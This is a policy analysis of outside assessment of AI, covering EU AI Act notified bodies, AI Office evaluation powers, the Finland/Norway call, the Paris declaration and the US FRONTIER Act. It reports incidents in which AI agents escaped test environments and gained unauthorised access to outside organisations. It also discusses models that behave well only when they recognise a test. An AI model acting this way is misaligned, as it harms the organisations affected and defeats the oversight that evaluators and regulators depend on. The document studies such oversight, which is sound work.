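The skills a notified body needs to assess AI in products depend on the procedure. EU product law sets out several standard procedures, called modules. In a type examination, the notified body examines a product's design, usually with a specimen, so it needs engineers who can test the product. In full quality assurance, it audits how the company designs, makes and checks its products, so it needs people who can tell whether a company follows its own procedures. The AI Act's own procedure combines an audit of the company with an examination of the system.

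Accreditation reflects these differences. For the Act's own procedure, European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, which Jacobs and colleagues think covers both the technical and the organisational side. A firm accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, would not be competent to assess a technical system, so the accreditation bodies also require product knowledge where a product law calls for that standard. With this addition, Jacobs and colleagues consider the demands on notified bodies adequate.

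They are much more critical of the procedures. Under the original Act, some products containing AI could have received a certificate without any audit of the company's quality management. Certifying without that audit is a poor way to check a system that keeps learning after sale, or whose behaviour is hard to predict. Software that reads scans might pass every test and then become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners. An assessor who had only tested the software wouldn't know whether the company was likely to notice.

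In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the audit compulsory for AI in products, but its draft removed the requirement to examine the technical documentation and, where necessary, test the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace the existing weakness with the opposite one. Under full quality assurance, a notified body could have approved a company's procedures without testing its AI. The final amendment requires both the audit and the technical examination, and keeps the notified body's rights to data, tests and, as a last resort, the model.

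This fixes the fault they identified, but it makes the notified body's job bigger. A firm that has spent years examining gas boilers would need people who can audit an AI developer and people who understand the developer's data before it could assess a boiler with AI in its safety controls.

### Who polices the market

A notified body controls the certificates of the companies that apply to it. It has no power to search for uncertified systems, fine their sellers or order a recall. Withdrawing a certificate can stop further sales, but copies already in hospitals may keep running until someone else acts.

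Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall a system, whether it was self-assessed or certified. When a system appears to present a risk, the authority evaluates it, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If a breach extends beyond the country's borders, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states. According to a recital that Springlex reproduces, this procedure should apply not only to high-risk systems but also to AI that the Act prohibits and to risky systems that break its transparency rules.

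The market surveillance authority would be the first outsider with power under the Act to stop the recruitment tool, and it would usually step in only after the tool had begun to reject people. It would also have to learn that something was wrong, and rejected applicants seldom know why a company turned them down. The July 2026 amendment may help. Under it, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

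Even for certified systems, the agency responsible for recalls may not be the first to hear of a problem. Notified bodies report refusals and withdrawals of certificates to the notifying authority, which supervises those bodies. Where a country gives market surveillance to another agency, a quick recall may depend on the two sharing information.

A certificate doesn't protect the provider from lawsuits either. Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU rules, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that the mark is no defence against product liability. This partly answers the objection that developers would use an outsider's approval to avoid responsibility.

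### The shortage of notified bodies

Notified bodies already certify medical devices that contain AI, but under medical device law. The AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, largely because the institutions that are supposed to check compliance aren't ready.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on notified bodies took effect on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 36*). That October, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical device notified bodies, feared that there would be too few notified bodies to assess AI, and that the shortage would delay new products and "massively hinder" the application of the Act. Team-NB also worried about the cost of hiring specialists. It suggested that the EU build on existing designations and consider compensating notified bodies for their rising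 costs.

Team-NB's members would benefit from both suggestions, but the European Commission soon confirmed there was a problem. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, acknowledged delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards. The Commission had requested those standards in May 2023, and a July 2026 paper by Jacobs and colleagues described them as still pending.

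The amendment of July 2026 therefore postponed the high-risk requirements. For the listed uses, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system on the market by the relevant date needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model without a certificate. However, providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The postponement therefore also gives companies more time to launch systems that may never need a certificate.

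The amendment is meant to speed up designation. Where the product law allows it, a firm can make a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A firm that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. For now, notified bodies for products can assess AI under their existing designation if their independence and competence have already been checked against the relevant parts of Article 31, but they must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

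The position of a notified body still waiting for an answer after that date is unclear. The preamble to the European Union's amendment describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article doesn't state that the power then ends. If the power does end then, it will do so six months before the requirements for AI in products apply.

The extra year didn't satisfy Team-NB. In a statement on the amendment, it complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". It expected that countries might be able to start designating notified bodies in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had passed the necessary measures. That would leave about 18 months for countries to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the medical devices that need a certificate. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices.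 On its timetable, no firm would hold an AI Act designation at the end of 2026, although neither Team-NB nor the Commission's proposal gives a count of designated firms.

### Bad preparation or a bad model?

Most of the evidence suggests that the EU missed its original dates because of bad preparation. Governments were late to name authorities, and standards bodies were late with the standards. The codes that a firm needs to describe its competence entered the law only in July 2026, almost a year after the rules on notified bodies took effect. Notified bodies might have coped if everyone else had been on time, especially since the Act requires their assessment for so few of the listed uses, so the missed dates don't show that outside assessment can't work. On this reading, the postponement is a reasonable remedy as long as governments use the time to prepare.

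The delay can also be seen as a fault of requiring a certificate before sale. Before a notified body can issue its first certificate, somebody has to write the standards, set up the authorities, designate the firms and train their staff, and a delay in one of these jobs makes the others harder. Without harmonised standards, for instance, providers of biometric systems cannot assess themselves, so notified bodies get more work and have no agreed criteria for doing it. AI may also change too quickly for such a slow process. When the Commission requested the standards in 2023, AI agents barely existed as commercial products, and the 2026 codes still class them as an emerging technology.

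A compulsory certificate also leaves legislators with an awkward choice if nobody is ready to issue it: keep products off the market or allow them to be sold without the check. The EU chose to allow them. Better preparation would have avoided this choice in 2026, but it could return whenever a new kind of AI arrives before assessors are able to check it.

The next two years should help show which explanation is better. If preparation was the main problem, designations should follow quickly once governments have passed the necessary measures, and notified bodies should be able to manage the queue before August 2028. If the standards and notified bodies are in place by then and companies still wait many months for an assessment, requiring certification before sale will itself look like the problem. A lasting shortage would also affect systems that don't need a notified body today, such as recruitment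 tools. The Commission must consider capacity before it extends outside assessment, so companies would probably keep assessing these tools themselves.

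## The view that public bodies should evaluate and intervene

Under the AI Act, a frontier developer answers to a public authority, though it needs no certificate. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand a developer's documents and test its model, and the Commission can require the developer to take the model off the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments also called for more outside evaluation of frontier models, though neither called for powers nearly as extensive.

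### Why a public authority

An order to stop selling a product can ruin a company and cut off customers who rely on it. People are more likely to accept such an order from a body that answers to elected politicians and the courts than from a private firm that answers to its clients. A company can challenge a public authority's mistake in court, and legislators can change the authority's powers if it keeps making mistakes.

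A public authority doesn't depend on the companies it checks for its income. A notified body that refuses a certificate may lose a client, but a government evaluator who reaches the same conclusion keeps their salary. The law can also give a public authority access that a private auditor would have to negotiate. An authority that supervises every developer can compare their confidential test results, which an auditor working for one of them can't do.

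Even so, a government is not neutral. Ministers may want a developer's investment, or want to use its model in the army, and a government that can stop a model on safety grounds could misuse that power against a company it dislikes. Public bodies also need people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the developers. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments risk depending on evidence from the companies they are trying to regulate.

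### Requests for information and evaluations

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, and must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The Commission may therefore learn of a model well before its release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

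The European Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a reason and a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

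Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code.

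The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access evaluators can have to a developer's model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include any access the developer's own employees have. Evaluators could study the model's weights (the numbers set during training), inspect the computers that run it, and examine or alter its internal state while it answers. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the work, and the Commission can specify how fast the connection must be.

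This is far more than most outside evaluators of frontier models get today. If the AI Office suspected that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, evaluators could compare what happens inside the model during tests and during ordinary use, although the methods for this are still imperfect. A notified body may examine a model's parameters only after every other reasonable means has failed, but these rules set no such condition for the Commission.

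The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might adjust the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

### Outside experts and the scientific panel

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check that the expert can protect the developer's secrets.

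A contract in the past year doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is practical because the people who know frontier models best have often worked with the companies that make them. If the Commission applied the test strictly, it could exclude organisations that test models by agreement with developers, but a loose reading might let a developer's recent contractor evaluate that developer.

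The developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may then end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. The experts only evaluate the model, and the Commission decides what to do about it.

The scientific panel has 60 members, listed in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, the first author of the proposal for four levels of frontier audits. Most work at universities. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for a developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. This makes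 the panel more representative of the people it serves, but leaves at most 12 places for experts from other countries, including Britain and the United States.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of all the members must support it, which means 31 people if every seat is filled. The AI Office may then use any of its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

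Panel members can decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative. If they need information from the developer, the member in charge must win the support of at least a third of the panel and then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office can refuse because of a foreseeable risk to confidentiality or data security. The rules also provide pay only for tasks that the Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid. This favours requested work, although the panel's most valuable function may be to notice what the Office has missed.

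### Required measures and fines

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a developer to comply with some of the Act's basic duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also make the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which a company can settle by promising to change its behaviour.

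The article uses the word "request" for all of these measures, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information or denying access for an evaluation. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

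The threat is smaller for a younger company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, and might expect to earn more than that from a successful model. Fines are also slow, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards give the decision much of its legitimacy, but the delay makes a fine of little use in an emergency.

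The July 2026 regulation therefore contains a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court because the power appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's own articles on evaluations, measures and fines.

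Even this interim power is weaker than a nuclear regulator's hold point, because the developer can release the model while the AI Office is still deciding. The Office therefore has to notice the danger and gather enough evidence before the launch. The Commission also couldn't use the power if a model was dangerous but its developer had broken no rule.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the Office very cooperative before August.

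Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests were the first use of the new powers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 providers received a request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or hadn't published a summary of their training data.

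In October Virkkunen gave more detail at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control.

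As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet demanded access to a model for an evaluation, required a developer to restrict one, or fined anybody.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Some of the Commission's strongest powers clearly suit models on sale. For example, it can require a developer to withdraw a product from European customers, but this power means little for a model that is still inside the company. If the Act does not cover such models, the AI Office could have no right to intervene before release, when these incidents occurred, even if it has the right to see everything about a model after release.

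Critics think the Office has been too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post" (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

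The Commission says that dialogue usually comes first and that it is ready to go further. Virkkunen said in Dublin that it would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. The complaint about July is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and used them within weeks. Its response to unsatisfactory answers will be a better test. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several large online platforms soon after it gained similar powers over them. None of those cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously.

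### A few dozen people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers were about to take effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 people in the AI Office, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If more than 30 providers received requests in August, the safety team had little more than one person per provider.

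One person can compare a company's answers with its published policies, but a proper evaluation of a frontier model needs a group of specialists. A team of 38 might manage a few evaluations at a time if it did little else.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the AI Office, which would bring the whole Office to 183 people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can bring in outside experts. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Commission can't solve its staffing problem just by hiring contractors.

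Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. This seems a sensible use of so few people, though smaller developers would get little attention. Since July 2026 the Office has also been responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office's enforcement procedures were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* for better protection for outsiders who supply information.

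Outsiders could make a small staff more effective. The Office has opened a complaints service for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another channel for firms that build products on another company's model. An employee who knows that a company has ignored a test result could save evaluators months of searching. But staff still have to read the complaints and work out which are true.

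Ordinary systems depend on national authorities, which many governments have been slow to set up. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. A rejected job applicant in one of the other countries might have struggled to find out whom to complain to.

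### What Finland and Norway asked for

The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from training the model or using it in-house. Attacks by such a model could still reach European computers. Some governments therefore want checks that work across borders.

On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement led by Finland and Norway. The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators "sufficient access" to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluators. They also ask UN members to build on existing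 mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution.

The institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories don't suggest that it could inspect a company without permission or stop a model, and they don't propose what states should do once they have met. The states might agree on a joint response, or they might disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

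The request for mandatory testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it asks companies to put the tests in their own protocols and doesn't call on governments to require them by law. The text leaves open who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, how much access is sufficient, and what happens if a model fails. The evaluators would have no power to delay a release and no explicit right to publish their findings.

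Leaders or ministers from 20 countries had signed by that day: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Komaitis put the number at more than 30 by mid-October.

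The United States and China weren't among the signatories that Stanciuc counted. Most of the leading developers are based in those two countries, so an agreement without them would mainly cover countries that buy frontier models. Britain, France, Japan and India were missing too, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its presidency of the G20.

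### The Paris declaration

France, Britain and Japan did sign a second statement on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron, and so did some of the companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, the other six being Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Google and Meta didn't sign.

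The declaration gives public authorities a clearer role than the September call did. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. They also promise credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation. They will publish the findings in a standard format, except for sensitive details, and create a shared public collection that could include testing methods and results. A small country that can't afford its own laboratory could then learn from tests done elsewhere.

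The developers make more cautious promises. They say they will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators very little access today could reasonably claim that it already keeps this promise.

The developers go further on shutdowns, committing to build mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, even during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, when the EU's power to order a withdrawal is least useful. But the developer would decide when to use the mechanism, and the text gives neither evaluators nor governments a specific power to order a shutdown. National authorities would have only the powers in their own laws.

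CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement powers. It also sets no common limit on risk that would oblige a developer to stop. The declaration may still be useful if governments turn its promises into law, since otherwise a company that breaks them faces mainly embarrassment.

### One institution or a network

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States didn't sign the declaration. The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves, as its September accord with American developers shows. It also objects to foreign regulators penalising American firms. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

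This objection has merit. An authority that orders an American model off its market imposes most of the cost on a company whose employees and shareholders can't vote it out. An international institution dominated by countries without frontier developers could do the same on a larger scale. But people outside the United States can't vote on what American developers release either, and they may suffer if a model helps somebody attack their hospitals. The threat of retaliation also weakens the claim that public authorities are independent. An official in Brussels may not need a developer's money, but will know that acting against an American company could start a trade dispute.

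Komaitis has a different objection to a global overseer. Komaitis agrees with the September call on mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but thinks countries should build their own expertise and then connect it. Komaitis's model is the internet, which no single institution runs. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names and other identifiers, and regional registries handle network addresses.

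Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the network, and the response was badly coordinated. Americans set up a coordination centre, but it didn't become a world authority. Other countries and industries created their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum let them share what they knew. Komaitis wants AI institutes to work together in much the same way. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a fault in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss, and an institute in London should be able to compare its results with Nairobi's.

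For this to work, the institutes would need common methods, secure ways to share information, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that they can handle frontier systems safely. Part of the network already exists. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Christoph, it is developing shared approaches to evaluation. The Paris signatories want it to help make results comparable.

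A network could probably start sooner than a new UN institution, and one member's mistake or political bias would do less damage because others could repeat its tests. It also wouldn't need Washington and Beijing to accept a common overseer. But the comparison with internet security is weakened, as Komaitis partly acknowledges, by the fact that a few companies control most of the computing power, expertise and access in AI. A response team in 1990 could disconnect an infected machine on its own network. If an AI institute in Nairobi finds a dangerous fault in an American model, it can publish a warning and advise the Kenyan government, but only the developer or the American authorities can stop the model at its source.

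The two ideas are compatible, since an international institution would need national institutes to do much of its testing. Their supporters disagree mainly about what should happen if those institutes find something alarming and the developer's government does nothing. A network could spread the warning and leave each country to protect itself. The kind of institution Finland and Norway propose could also call governments together, but it would still need the developer's government to act.

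## The view that government should license private verifiers and keep the power to stop

The European Commission can order a frontier model off the market, but it has only a small staff to help it decide when. The fourth view is that private firms should do most of the examining, because they can usually recruit specialists faster than a government department and pay them more. The government would decide which firms are good enough and keep the power to stop a model in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sets out this arrangement in detail. It resembles an older proposal for "regulatory markets".

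### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the general idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. The regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies. Each one directly regulates the companies that have chosen it, and the government checks that the regulators are achieving the outcomes.

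For example, a government might decide that no chatbot may give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. One private regulator might send testers to attack each chatbot every week, and another might write software that watches for suspicious conversations. An AI company could choose whichever was cheaper or less disruptive, as long as both worked.

Unlike an EU notified body, a private regulator would write its own requirements and invent its own methods, so it wouldn't have to wait for official standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, treats competition between private regulators as a way to discover better forms of oversight. It also predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of this work.

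Private regulators could also adapt their services to governments that want different outcomes. Hadfield and Clark therefore think private regulators need not coordinate worldwide, which would spare them some of the diplomacy that an international institution requires.

The government must still be able to check whether private regulators are achieving the outcomes it set. With recruitment tools, it could count how many applicants from each group pass the screening. But it can't tell whether a private regulator with a clean record is competent or lucky when the outcome to avoid is a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets won't work in all circumstances, but urge governments to move quickly to allow them.

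### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control, so the bill does not cover recruitment software.

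The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and hire a third party each year to audit whether it has followed the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization". The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

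A company with a modest framework could follow it and pass the audit. The bill limits this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, but only the verifier would check whether a particular company's precautions match the risks of its models.

The two checks apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing would escape them, even if it used a very powerful model in-house. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but can't lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

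The bill applies a much lighter competence test to auditors than to verifiers. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It needs no licence, so the developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

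### Getting and keeping a licence

A firm that wants to be a verifier must send the Under Secretary a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan also lists any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work. The bill itself sets no minimum qualifications.

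Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise. The Under Secretary needs enough expertise to recognise a bad plan, but judging a few plans should take far fewer people than examining every developer.

It is unclear how a firm could show that it is independent of the industry. The developer hires the verifier, and the bill provides no other source of money, so a firm that did only this work would get all its income from AI companies. In the rules, the Under Secretary would have to define independence in a way that permits these fees. The Under Secretary would also have to decide whether a verifier's fee may depend on its findings, because the bill bans such payments only for the annual audit.

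Verifiers also apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and an expert on cyberattacks may know little about how much a model will speed up medical research. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to do more good.

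The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if a change compromises its independence. A verifier also loses its licence if it breaks its duties under the bill, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short of the standard, even if nobody has been hurt. It can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them.

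This rule gives the verifier a strong reason to put bad news in writing. But a nervous verifier might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find. The requirement that the recommended corrections be adequate should discourage this a little, since a vague warning wouldn't count. Also, if only two or three firms held licences, revoking one might leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

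Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. Someone who lost only property couldn't sue the verifier. Without some protection, few firms might accept work in which one mistake could cost billions of dollars. But the EU requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, which gives insurers a reason to watch them. The American bill lacks that check and sets no fines for verifiers.

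### What verifiers see and whom they tell

A very large developer must give its verifier prompt access to unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. This includes access to models that the company uses only in-house. The verifier must disclose any material limit on what it could see. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to $1 million a day.

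The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer cannot withhold a bad one. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

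Half-yearly reports could miss a model that a company trained and released between them. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier determines that new information, new capabilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

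The developer doesn't have to wait for the verifier's approval before releasing or using a model. It isn't clearly obliged to follow the verifier's recommendations either. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but "corrective action" could mean action by developers or by verifiers. A developer could apparently reject every recommendation, as long as it explained why every six months, honestly and on time.

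### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

If a verifier finds that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order can be narrow, such as banning one feature until the company adds a safeguard.

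The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit. The developer need not have broken a rule, so the power is broader than the European Commission's interim measures, which require initial evidence of a breach. The Secretary's power also extends to training and internal use.

The Secretary can issue an order only if the risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". A verifier might conclude that a company's safeguards are weak and will probably fail when its next model arrives in a year. The verifier could report this, but the Secretary might have no grounds for an order until the danger was close. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

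An emergency order is first issued provisionally, on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless there is no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes all 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order.

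A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding on the current facts each time. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and someone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

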